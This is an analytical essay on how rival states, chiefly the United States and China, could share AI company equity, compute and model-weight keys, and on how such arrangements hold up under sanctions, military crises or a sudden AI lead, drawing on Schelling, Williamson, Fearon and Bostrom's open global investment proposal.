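# Designing AI equity stakes and shared compute to survive crises between rivals

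## What rivals would share, and how a crisis tests it

In the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), entanglement means that rival states own, host or control parts of the same AI assets, so that a state that harms its rival also harms itself. The assets could be shares in a company, a computing site, the files that make up a trained model, or the digital keys that let the machines run. The United States and China are the most obvious pair. No two rival powers are publicly known to own an advanced AI project together. The case for and against entanglement therefore rests on theory, published proposals, and other industries in which partners shared something valuable and then fell out.

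### The assets, and why states want them

An AI company here means a firm that develops AI models and sells their use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as three technical inputs to a model. Skilled people combine these inputs. In training, chips run the algorithm over vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Training uses more compute than any other part of development. Frontier compute means the large clusters of advanced chips on which companies train and run the most capable models. These clusters often have thousands of chips in one data centre and use a lot of electricity.

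Chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a few firms dominate, and whoever holds them can stop others from using them. Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, as intangible goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A partner expelled from a shared data centre therefore loses the machines that day. If it is expelled from a joint project, it may keep a copy of the weights and run the model on suitable hardware at home, and nobody can easily prove that the copy has been deleted.

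States value these assets partly for financial reasons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a significant part of the big American technology companies' value depends on their AI prospects, so failing to earn from frontier AI could damage the whole US stock market.

Security matters at least as much. In the opinion essay *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026), a critic of the contest, describes matching fears. American officials suspect that people in China could use American models against critical US infrastructure, and China's leaders worry about American attacks on their own networks. He writes that US authorities use export controls to decide which American models go to the general public, which go only to approved users, and which stay off the market. He adds that China is moving towards a rule that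 its most capable models stay closed, although Chinese companies have usually let anyone download the weights. The US government had already begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, on national security grounds, and has widened the restrictions since, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

### Profits, votes, access and control

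Rivals who agree to share an AI project could share any of its profits, votes, access or control. Profits are a claim on the money the project earns. Votes are a say in its decisions. Access is the use of its computing. Control is the practical power to make the assets work or stop working. It comes from physical possession of the building and machines, or from cryptographic keys (secret codes without which the chips or the model's weights are useless). An equity stake, a share in a company's ownership, may carry profits, votes or both, but it does not by itself carry access or control.

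Different parties can hold the rights to an AI company's profits, a veto over its sale, access to its chips and physical control of its models. Suppose Country A hosts a company called Meridian, which trains its models in one large data centre. A state fund from Country B owns a fifth of Meridian's shares, in a class that pays dividends but carries no votes. A foundation holds one special share, which pays nothing but allows it to veto a sale of the company. A university in B rents a tenth of the chips by the hour and owns nothing. Country A's interior ministry has no shares and rents no chips, but it guards the data centre and holds the only key that decrypts the model weights. If A and B quarrel, the university could lose access to the chips while the fund continues to receive its dividends on time.

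Chinese companies faced something close to the university's position in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. This time the measures covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese customers lost access even though the data centres did not need to change owners, and Gulf News mentions reports that the loss has slowed the development of some Chinese models.

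A government can also gain control through law alone, without owning shares in the company or holding a seat on its board. MacCarthy calls American export directives an effective "kill switch" for US models, since foreign customers could lose access overnight without being told why. Readers therefore can't learn much from a headline such as "B buys 20 percent of A's leading laboratory" until they know from the terms which of the four B has bought.

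### The case for entangling rivals

Proponents of shared stakes argue that if the first country to build very powerful AI takes most of the gains, the country in second place has strong reasons to cut corners, steal the leader's work or sabotage it. A share in the leader's success would weaken each of those motives. The second country would earn something even if it lost the race, and theft or sabotage would reduce the value of its own stake. Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, which would let investors around the world buy into AI companies, relies mostly on sharing profits. Proposals for a multinational project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) rely more on votes and joint control.

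The idea of sharing benefits to reduce rivalry predates its use between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a catalogue of research questions, lists sharing benefits and windfalls between companies as one way to soften winner-takes-all competition among AI projects in the United States.

Cross-holdings reduce the financial reward for winning but not the military one. Suppose each of two rivals holds a share *s* of the other's AI industry, and that the industry that comes first will be worth *V* and the other nothing. The winner keeps (1 − *s*)*V* and the loser collects *sV*, so winning is worth (1 − 2*s*)*V* more than losing. This difference is *V* with no cross-holdings and 0.8*V* with holdings of 10 percent, and it reaches zero only when each side owns half of the other's industry. Winning also brings benefits that dividends cannot share, above all military advantage. If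 these are worth *M*, the total gain from winning is (1 − 2*s*)*V* + *M*, and changing *s* does not reduce *M*. The loser faces a similar calculation over sabotage, which would cost it *sV* but prevent the rival from gaining *M*.

Much therefore depends on whether rivals race for money or for safety from each other. The closest formal work concerns companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories with two reasons to hurry: each counts only its own share of a danger that falls on everyone, and each wants the prize for leading. With three laboratories, removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and coordination, but only 39 percent if the laboratories already count the common danger in full. When one key probability is lowered from 75 to 25 percent, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

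This is decent support for the idea that the prize matters, but weaker support for cross-holdings as the remedy. Cross-holdings of a realistic size reduce the prize without removing it. The players in the model are firms competing for a commercial prize, whereas a government would also consider *M*. Nor does a stake in a rival set a rule about speed, and the same paper finds that a common rule reduces risk much more than one laboratory's restraint does.

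A second argument for entanglement is that it could reassure rivals about a project's purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that adversaries of the United States would probably doubt that a purely American project was peaceful, and would fear its use against their security or the stability of their regimes. A rival with votes, inspectors or keys inside the project could check, which dividends would not allow it to do. But the paper also counts joint decision-making, benefit-sharing and security among the drawbacks, for the US government, of bringing in companies and allies. Those problems seem unlikely to be smaller when the partner is China.

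### Crises, and the ways an arrangement fails

Most of these arrangements would look fine when relations are calm. A crisis here means an event that suddenly makes one partner expect to do better by breaking the arrangement than by keeping it, or fear that the other partner has reached the same conclusion.

Sanctions are the most ordinary kind of crisis. They can stop payments, chips, software or staff from crossing a border, and they often reach the shared asset by accident because officials wrote them for another purpose. They also change what the asset is worth to the party they hit, because a partner that has built a substitute has less to lose by leaving. Gulf News reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have told investors that Chinese laboratories will need to rely more on domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training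 its next flagship model on its own chips.

A military confrontation is rarer but puts property at much greater risk. Both armed forces take the possibility seriously enough to meet about it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a working group on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and another in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, on unsafe encounters between their forces. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. If ships collide near Taiwan and people die, the fate of a jointly owned data centre will depend on its host, the state where it is located and whose police and courts have power over it, and shares alone will not give foreign owners access.

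The third kind of crisis, a sudden AI lead, requires no hostile act. A laboratory in one country trains a model that is far ahead of anything the other side has. The leader may then decide that it can do without its partner, while the follower may conclude that it has weeks to copy the weights or disable the machines before the gap becomes permanent. Entanglement exists largely to keep rivals calm in this situation, but this is also when a fixed percentage of future profits looks least like fair compensation.

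Under any of these pressures, an arrangement can fail through seizure, leverage or attack. Seizure is the plainest of the three. In the Meridian example, Country A could nationalise the company, leaving B's fund with only a lawsuit. A could also act less openly by forcing a sale, taxing away the dividends or cancelling the rights attached to B's shares. All of these are expropriation, a government's taking of an owner's property or its value. The host has the best opportunity to seize assets, but its partner can do so too. If B's researchers copied the model's weights before leaving, Meridian would still have the model, but B would have taken most of what made it worth guarding.

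Leverage is the ability to extract concessions by threatening to withhold, seize or disable something the other side needs. For example, A might tell B that the university may keep its chips if B drops a tariff. Nothing changes hands, and A can use this leverage repeatedly without formally leaving the arrangement. A doesn't even need to state the threat if B knows A can carry it out.

In an attack, a partner or an outsider destroys, disables or steals the asset. A third country that fears a joint American and Chinese project has a motive to attack it, and so does a criminal group that wants the model weights.

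Protecting against one failure can invite another. Suppose B fears seizure and insists on an off-switch for Meridian's chips, which would let B disable them without holding the hardware. A could then no longer capture a running data centre. But B would gain leverage over A's leading company, and a hacker who stole B's code could shut the data centre down remotely. A binding stake, meaning one that works as collateral its holder forfeits by cheating, has to survive all three dangers at once.

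### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, within their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

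After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but public reporting up to 4 December does not show whether it took place. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

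These announcements do not involve shared ownership, computing or keys, and the talks can go ahead without such sharing. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for its own reasons and the two exchange warnings and testing methods. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus. He also thinks the talks do not depend on trust, because officials who cannot verify a promise can still learn a good deal from how well their counterparts understand a risk. He concedes that this approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. He also says that the dialogue must not become a way for China to offer more safety work in return for looser American controls on chips. A joint computing site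 would come very close to that trade.

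## What makes a shared stake binding

No court can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. Economists and strategists have studied agreements that courts can't enforce for decades, between companies as well as states. Their usual remedy is collateral, something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks the agreement. Many call it a hostage, after the old practice of sending a relative to live with a rival ruler.

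### Promises that no court enforces

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains why the right to be sued is useful to corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because it would have no way to bind itself. Schelling argues that an agreement needs a binding promise whenever it leaves one side an incentive to cheat. If the law will not enforce that promise, the parties have to change their own incentives. Competing firms might exchange shares, for example, and two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

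In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats nuclear deterrence as a huge exchange of hostages. Each side leaves its population exposed to the other's weapons, and neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Entanglement through AI assets is a much milder version, since each side exposes property rather than people.

Collateral can also benefit the party that gives it. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) models a supplier that buys machinery useless for any other customer, and a buyer that may cancel its order after learning what the product is worth. In an invented example, the machinery costs 10, making the product costs another 30, and the product is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to charge 50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer forfeits 10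 whenever it cancels, the supplier breaks even at a price of 40, and the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than the 30 it costs to make. By the same logic, a state that puts something valuable at risk should be able to get better terms in a shared AI project than a state that offers only assurances.

### Dear to the giver, of little use to the holder

Williamson gives several reasons to distrust cash as collateral, though it looks ideal in this model because both sides know what it is worth and it compensates the supplier for a cancelled order. The supplier could provoke a cancellation, or find a technical breach, to keep the deposit. It could also claim to have bought machinery that it never bought. A bigger deposit makes both tricks more attractive.

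The host of a shared data centre could falsely accuse its partner's engineers of trying to copy the model weights, declare a breach and keep the partner's chips. The terms of forfeiture therefore need to depend on something both sides can observe. Schelling notes that bargainers often have to settle for an observable substitute for what they care about, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales because nobody can measure his effort. A limit on the number of chips in use is easier to check than a promise not to do dangerous research.

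Williamson's best-known advice is to choose collateral that the giver values highly and the holder has little use for. In his dated example, a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017) uses "hostage" only for assets like this and "collateral" for those that both sides value about equally.

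A drawback of using an asset of little use to anyone else is that the holder may not know how much the giver values it. Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia as a guarantee against an American nuclear attack. He thought the guarantee would be real but doubted that the Russians could be sure of it.

Holders sometimes misjudge how well a hostage will secure a promise. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's young son William as security for a promise to surrender. John used the delay to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he could make more sons. William failed as security both because his father did not value him enough and because Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

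Williamson's article *Credible Commitments* (1983), the basis for his book's chapters on the subject, has drawn a related objection. Published reading notes reject its argument on the ground that the holder will do whatever benefits it most once the deal has broken down. This objection is fair where forfeiture needs a decision that would hurt the holder, but it has less force where the loss happens by itself. If Country B's agents wrecked the data centre of Meridian, the imaginary company in Country A, the shares that B's fund owns would lose value without anyone in A deciding to punish B.

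### How much collateral is enough

Suppose that a party to a shared project is thinking of breaking the agreement. Let *G* be what it would gain by doing so, *K* the worth of its collateral and *p* the chance that it would forfeit that collateral. Let *V* be the value to it of continued cooperation, which would end. It does better to keep the deal if

*p* × *K* + *V* ≥ *G*

All the numbers in this example are invented. With *G* = 100, *V* = 40 and *p* = 0.6, future cooperation offsets 40 of the temptation, and the collateral has to offset the other 60. Because the party has only a 60 percent chance of losing the collateral, *K* must be at least 100. If a crisis raises *G* to 150 and cuts *V* to 10, the amount the collateral has to offset grows from 60 to 140, and the minimum *K* rises to about 233. The temptation rises by half, but the collateral needed more than doubles because cooperation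 also loses most of its value.

Even if forfeiture were certain, the party would still come out 40 ahead by breaking the original bargain, after losing its collateral of 100 and the remaining 10 of cooperation. Schelling adds that a penalty too small to outweigh the temptation does not bind the party that accepts it and only adds to that party's losses.

The formula also assumes that the other side always notices the breach and ends the cooperation, but sabotage and theft are often secret. If the party loses *K* and *V* only when the breach is discovered, and the probability of discovery is *p*, the condition becomes *p* × (*K* + *V*) ≥ *G*. With a 60 percent chance of discovery, the collateral needed in calm times rises from 100 to 127.

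The holder will leave the collateral alone only if seizing it would bring losses at least equal to what the collateral is worth to the holder. Those losses include cooperation and any collateral that the holder itself might forfeit. A holder that has posted nothing and values cooperation at 40 can't safely hold anything worth more than 40 to it. In the crisis, that limit falls to 10. A cash deposit of 233 would stop the giver from cheating, but it would give the holder a strong reason to cheat.

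Swapping deposits does not solve this. If each side holds collateral of the same size from the other, whichever side breaks the deal risks its own deposit but keeps its rival's. The condition is then

*p* × *K* + *V* ≥ *G* + *W*

Cash is worth as much to the holder as to the giver (*W* equals *K*), so cash deposits of any size at best cancel out. The swap can work if the collateral is worth only a tenth as much to the holder as to the giver, but each side would have to post 120 in calm times and 280 to withstand the crisis.

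### Whom each arrangement binds

In the Meridian example, B loses money if it sabotages the company, and A can cancel B's shares if B misbehaves in some other way. A has no property at risk, so if it cancels the shares without cause, it loses only what it hoped to gain from later dealings with B and other investors. The stake therefore binds B more than A, unless B can take something comparable from A.

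| Arrangement | What B risks by cheating | What A risks by cheating | Whom it binds more |
|---|---|---|---|
| B owns shares in A's company | The shares, through damage or cancellation | Future investment | B |
| A and B own equal stakes in each other's companies | Its stake in A's company | Its stake in B's company | Both, against sabotage; neither much, if each can cancel the other's stake |
| B puts its own chips in A's data centre | The chips and the work on them | Future deliveries of chips | B |
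| B deposits cash with A | The deposit | Future dealings | B, while A gains by keeping the cash |
| A gives B a copy of its model weights | Later versions of the model | Publication of the weights | A, though B already has the model |
| A and B each hold one of two keys that the machines need | Use of the machines | Use of the machines | Whichever needs the machines more |

Of these assets, a key that works only with a second key comes closest to Williamson's ideal. It is worth almost nothing to whoever seizes it, and withholding it stops the machines for both sides. Schelling gives the older example of partners who tear a treasure map in half. How strongly a key binds depends on how much each side needs the machines. A side with other machines at home can use its key as leverage.

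Shares lose value automatically when their owner damages the company, but they are weaker against other kinds of cheating. When a host cancels foreign shares, the remaining owners get the dividends, so the shares may be worth nearly as much to the host's side as to the foreigner. Legal protection for shares also varies by host. Finally, an owner who can sell before the shares lose value risks nothing. Williamson makes this point about franchises, where the threat of termination does not deter a cheating shop owner who can sell the franchise to the highest bidder. Similarly, B's stake in Meridian is useless as collateral if B's fund can sell the shares the week before B sabotages the company.

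Cash is easy to value and top up, but it needs an outside custodian because any rival holding it would be tempted to keep it. Chips are a greater temptation, because a rival that is short of computing power may value them even more than their owner did. US export controls have put Chinese companies in roughly that position. The remedy, as with Schelling's ruined island, is to make the chips worth much less to whoever seizes them, by designing them not to run without the owner's code.

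Model weights make the worst collateral of the five. The holder gets full use of the model on the first day, while the giver keeps its own copy and loses only secrecy. The holder also cannot convincingly return the weights, since it could have kept a copy.

### Why a sound bargain decays

A bargain can satisfy both conditions at first and still fail a few years later, even if the parties signed it in good faith. The economist Raymond Vernon described one way this happens in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call his "obsolescing bargain" the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. A government that wants a mine has to offer a foreign company good terms, because the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it,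 so the investment becomes an unintended hostage and the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. Eden, writing about Vernon's book, places the idea in the natural resource sector and notes that the parties are in asymmetric positions, since the state confers legitimacy on the companies within its borders.

A shared data centre would follow part of this pattern. Before construction, the host needs foreign money and chips, so its *V* is high and there is little to seize. Once the machines are running, *G* is much higher. But chips age much faster than mines, so a host that depends on its partner for the next generation still has a reason not to seize the centre. It loses that reason if it learns to make good chips itself. For model weights, the temptation to seize them rises abruptly at the end of a training run, when the partners have spent the money and the result fits on a set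 of disks.

Fear of seizure can distort a project long before any seizure occurs. In *Denying the Temptation to GRAB*, Wernerfelt and Zeckhauser study how the possibility of expropriation affects which risky projects companies choose. If a host is most likely to seize a major success, foreign partners have less reason to aim for one, and a joint frontier laboratory would struggle to keep up with a national one.

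The obsolescing bargain may be out of date. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that governments can no longer easily renegotiate resource contracts because investment treaties protect the investors. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, also see a treaty between the host country and the investor's home country as a remedy, since it makes it harder for the host to change terms it has accepted. Both works are about natural resources. A treaty that makes seizure expensive will deter a government that wants more revenue from a copper mine, but it seems much less likely to deter a great power that believes a seized AI model would protect it from attack.

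The second explanation for decay comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly that some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to such a division. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power to a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

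Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two equally strong states dispute something worth 20 this year and 100 over all later years. War would settle the dispute for good, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so each expects 50 from a war now. Next year, one of them will be strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. It could then expect 80 from a war, so it would leave its rival at most 20. Even if the rising state gives up the full 20 this year, the weakening state can expect no more than 40 from waiting, so it fights now.

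Both states would prefer a deal that gave the weakening state everything this year and 35 later, for a total of 55, and left the rising state with 65. The rising state would promise this now, but it would have no reason to keep the promise a year later. If its chance of winning rose only to 60 percent, it could credibly leave its rival up to 50 later, and peace would hold. So a state can grow stronger without causing a war if it grows slowly enough that concessions today can make up for its rival's weakness later.

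*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to a state close to building superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk that a rival would attack first, mainly because the leading state could not make a credible promise about how it would use its new power. The essay does not test this argument against history, and the argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But if both governments make that assumption, they may behave as the essay predicts even if they are wrong.

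Shared stakes face the same difficulty in a less violent form. If the crisis in the earlier example builds up over six months, the leader's collateral has to rise from 100 to 233, or by about 22 a month. But the leader has less and less reason to add collateral, because it needs its partner less. The chance of forfeiture may also fall, since a state with much better AI could recover its assets by force or by hacking whoever holds them. Powell's third category also fits shared computing closely, because chips or weights handed over as security would make the follower stronger. The leader therefore has good reason to refuse such a demand.

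### Small stages, repeated dealings and reciprocal stakes

Partners need never expose everything at once. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but neither wants to pay first. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, each can test the other without ever risking more than one payment.

By the same arithmetic, a shared project needs less collateral when it is divided into stages. If the calm-weather example is split into ten equal stages, cheating at any stage gains the party 10, and each completed stage is worth 4 to it. At the start, the 40 still to come is enough to deter cheating. At the last stage only 4 is left, but collateral of 10 covers the gap, compared with the 100 needed for the undivided project.

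The small deposit can protect a whole series of deals. Williamson cites the economist Lester Telser's finding that a series with a known end unravels, because each side expects the other to cheat in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on. Telser proposes leaving the end date uncertain, but a deposit that covers the last round stops the unravelling even when everyone knows the date.

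Repeated dealings can also restrain a host, particularly if it deals with many partners that act together. A medieval ruler could rob one foreign merchant and keep trading with the rest. Merchant guilds could organise a boycott by all of them, which made the ruler's promise of safety believable. According to adambrown.info's notes on *Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, trade increased after the guilds formed, and the theory predicts that rulers would have encouraged the guilds. A consortium of ten states could protect its members from a host in the same way, provided the other nine would leave if the host robbed one of them.

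Reciprocal stakes reduce the temptation to keep what the other side has put up. Williamson recommends that each side invest in specialised assets that are worth much less outside the relationship. One country might build a power station that only the shared data centre needs, while the other supplies chips that only its own engineers can maintain. Both lose if the project ends, and neither gains much by seizing the other's assets. The protection lasts only while both depend on the project to a similar degree.

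These remedies work best when progress is gradual. Staging fails if a single training run produces a model so capable that its owner no longer values the remaining stages, since *G* then arrives all at once. Partners who fear this outcome have to arrange the collateral beforehand, while neither knows who will lead. In the example of the two states, the rising state could preserve the peace by depositing something now that it would forfeit if it later withheld the promised 35. If the chance of forfeiture were 60 percent and the state had no other reason to keep its word, the deposit would have to be worth at least 58. It would also have to be held where the rising state could not seize it, even once that state had a 90 percent chance of winning a war.

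## Shares in AI companies held by rival states

Company shares need fewer new rules and institutions than anything else rivals could own jointly, because companies already sell shares to foreigners and courts have long settled disputes between shareholders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest proposal for using them in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He suggests that one or more companies build AGI, that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them, and that the host government promise not to seize the result. He calls this "open global investment" and presents it as an imperfect alternative to a state-run crash programme or an international laboratory.

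### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary company called AGI Corp, which is incorporated in the United States and publicly traded. Private investors, pension funds, charities and state funds buy its shares. He wants the host government to encourage foreign governments and their citizens to buy shares too, even if it regards them as strategic rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. He does not choose between having one such company and having several, though he notes that the American industry is already fairly close to the second arrangement.

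The shares would come in classes that all earn profits but carry different numbers of votes. The proposal's illustrative figures are one vote for a Class A share, ten for Class B and 1,000 for Class C. Anyone in the world might be allowed to buy Class A shares. Only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or Class C shares, and founders might receive Class C.

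Share classes with different voting rights can give a rival a large share of the profits but little control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI Corp has 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C, and that every share earns the same dividend. A rival that reaches the 20 percent limit by buying 200 million Class A shares receives a fifth of the dividends but casts only 1.7 percent of the votes. The holders of Class C receive 1 percent of the dividends and cast 85 percent of the votes. A nervous host could probably accept that sale, but the rival would gain almost no influence over the company.

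The 20 percent limit is hard to apply because it requires knowing who really owns each share. A state can buy through a fund in a third country, or buy into another company that holds the stock. Bostrom notes that investors from unfriendly countries can already get a diluted stake in private American laboratories through listed investors such as SoftBank. Without a register of the real owners, the limit would stop only those who buy openly.

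The host would keep ordinary government powers. It could block a product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet the technical staff. It would give up the power to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreign shareholders to sell.

The plan invites rivals to invest but also allows chip restrictions against them. In the single-company version, the host may help AGI Corp by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. In the basic model, the United States remains free to limit chip exports to its rivals, and Bostrom suggests that it could offer the right to buy Class C shares to countries that join in such restrictions. Under such restrictions, a Chinese fund would be investing in a company that profits from the shortage of chips in Chinese laboratories.

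### What each protection adds when the host wants out

Bostrom lists several measures that could make the host's promise believable. Each can be judged by what it would do if the host changed its mind. In the running example, that would mean Country A's cabinet deciding to get rid of the Country B fund that owns a fifth of Meridian.

The simplest measure is for officials to pledge their support for investors at the start and repeat the pledge from time to time, ideally in laws and treaties. An informal pledge isn't backed by property, so A forfeits nothing directly by breaking it. But the pledge does make the breach obvious to other investors, and ministers who oppose the seizure can quote it. A new government can always answer that its predecessor made the promise.

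Lobbying makes it politically harder for a government to act against a company. Bostrom notes that American defence contractors have protected themselves fairly well by lobbying heavily, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. He expects AI companies to find this harder, since they may earn enormous windfall profits, employ few people relative to their value and be blamed for jobs lost to automation. B also can't rely on Meridian's lobbyists, who work for the company. If the cabinet offers to leave Meridian alone once B's fund is no longer a shareholder, the management may well advise B to sell.

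For legal protection, Bostrom looks to the ways oil and mining companies limit their political risk in unstable countries. A holding company abroad could own Meridian's patents and software copyright. But A's police could still enter the data centre and copy the model weights, and the holding company would have only a right to sue. An investment treaty would let B bring a claim before arbitrators whom A does not control. The United States and China, the two most likely partners, have no such treaty, despite years of negotiation. A treaty also gives limited help inside the United States, where courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

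Keeping assets outside A's territory protects foreign shareholders without relying on a court. If some of Meridian's data centres or copies of its weights are abroad, A can seize only those at home, and the host governments could seize the others in return. Bostrom adds a scheme in which foreign governments hold keys and enough of them together can halt the machines. Unlike the other protections, these two change what A physically gets by breaking the deal. A's security officials would also resist them most, since every copy of the weights abroad is another that could be stolen.

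Bostrom particularly emphasises investment by elites. If politicians, business families and pension funds in A own Meridian shares, they have a personal reason to oppose confiscation. He compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors before building something expensive in a country with uncertain law. This should help against a plan to nationalise the whole company, but much less against a seizure aimed only at B. If A cancels only B's fifth of the shares, every remaining owner's claim on the profits rises by a quarter. A's elites would defend B only if they feared the precedent more than they liked the gain, and they would have little to fear from a law that names one foreign adversary.

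This is a serious gap, because the model depends on powerful people defending property in general, but in a crisis between rivals a government may be tempted to single out one owner. A neutral holder could narrow the gap by pooling B's shares with those of A's pension savers, so that A could not easily harm B without also harming its own savers.

### Whether property rights would hold

The first argument for the model is that the laws and habits protecting property are old, familiar and well tested. Bostrom thinks they may prove more reliable than an institution invented specially for AGI, and they are certainly quicker to use. This argument is strong for ordinary investments in the United States, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it in American courts.

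Once a government declares an asset vital to security, its own security law largely decides what the owner keeps. A recent example comes from Britain, which has independent courts and a long record of protecting investors. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, had to sell a broadband business on national security grounds. According to Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale*, the group told the UK Supreme Court that the government had unlawfully deprived it of the business's market value. LetterOne may still win some compensation, but it is not arguing for the return of the business, which has already been sold.

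Sanctions can greatly reduce the value of a claim without cancelling it. On 30 October 2026 the English Court of Appeal ruled against VTB, a Russian bank under British sanctions, over the winding-up of its London subsidiary. Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the government's licence for the winding-up did not extinguish VTB's underlying rights as a creditor. Lawyers warned that the restrictions still leave such rights worth much less in practice, according to Law360's *VTB Ruling Limits Reach Of Sanctions Over Creditor Rights*. B's fund could similarly remain the undisputed owner of a fifth of Meridian but have no way to collect a dividend.

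A host government can take away most of the shares' value without seizing them. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US president make companies disclose what they can do and put government orders first, in extreme cases at controlled prices. If a government took most of Meridian's computing for its army at a low fixed price, B would keep all its shares but they would lose most of their value. The pledges in Bostrom's model cover nationalisation, punitive taxes and forced sales, but the host keeps broad powers to regulate. It would be hard to draft a clause that separates honest safety regulation from regulation used to drain the shares' value.

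Property norms are also untested on an asset that might decide the balance of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, considers whether the first AGI project could become powerful enough to be a de facto world government. It predicts that the country hosting a private project would watch the company and, once its power became clear, take control by force or threaten to. Bostrom accepts that the temptation would be strong, which is why he wants the extra protections. In later discussion of his paper, he answered doubts about American promises by pointing out that foreign investors still want US assets and that the yield on 30-year government bonds is not very high by historical standards. This is decent evidence that investors expect the United States to pay its debts, but much weaker evidence that it would honor a Chinese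 state fund's stake in the AI lab its military depends on most.

The same doubt arises in reverse if the leading company is Chinese. Bostrom calls his model geographically neutral, since any technologically capable country could act as host. But the model's main attraction is that it relies on settled property rights, and foreign investors in China have weaker protection against the state and the ruling party. He has replied that a Chinese company would fit the model only if foreign investors had reasonably reliable assurances, so the objection makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. This is a fair reply, but an American pension fund's decision to buy would depend on how likely those assurances are to hold.

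### Whether shareholders could control the company

The next step in the argument is that investors will defend the arrangement, partly by using their votes. Forethought objects that corporate governance was not designed to handle political power and has not been tested at doing so. It argues that a private company would by default align its AGI to either its chief executive or its governing bodies. The chief executive could outwit the board, collude with the largest shareholders, or stop obeying them once the AGI made him powerful enough.

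Bostrom answers that a government project could go wrong in the same way, because AGI could make a coup easier by automating policing, propaganda and military work. He adds that in his model the company and the host each have enough power to stop the other from doing something dangerous, whereas a national project has no second veto. The two vetoes are a reasonable defence against one man taking over, but they do little for the foreign shareholder. They belong to the company's leaders and the host, and a rival with 1.7 percent of the votes has neither.

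Forethought argues that the possibility of a project turning into a world government strengthens the case for several democratic governments running it together, though it doesn't claim that this would be best all things considered. It also argues that this possibility makes it more important to give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the weights or attack. Forethought would still be reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. Shares that pay dividends but carry few votes could provide some of the benefits, but the assurances about sovereignty would have to come from other arrangements.

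### Whether a rival with shares would race less

The last step matters most for peace between rivals. If B owns part of A's leading company, B should be less desperate to beat or sabotage that company.

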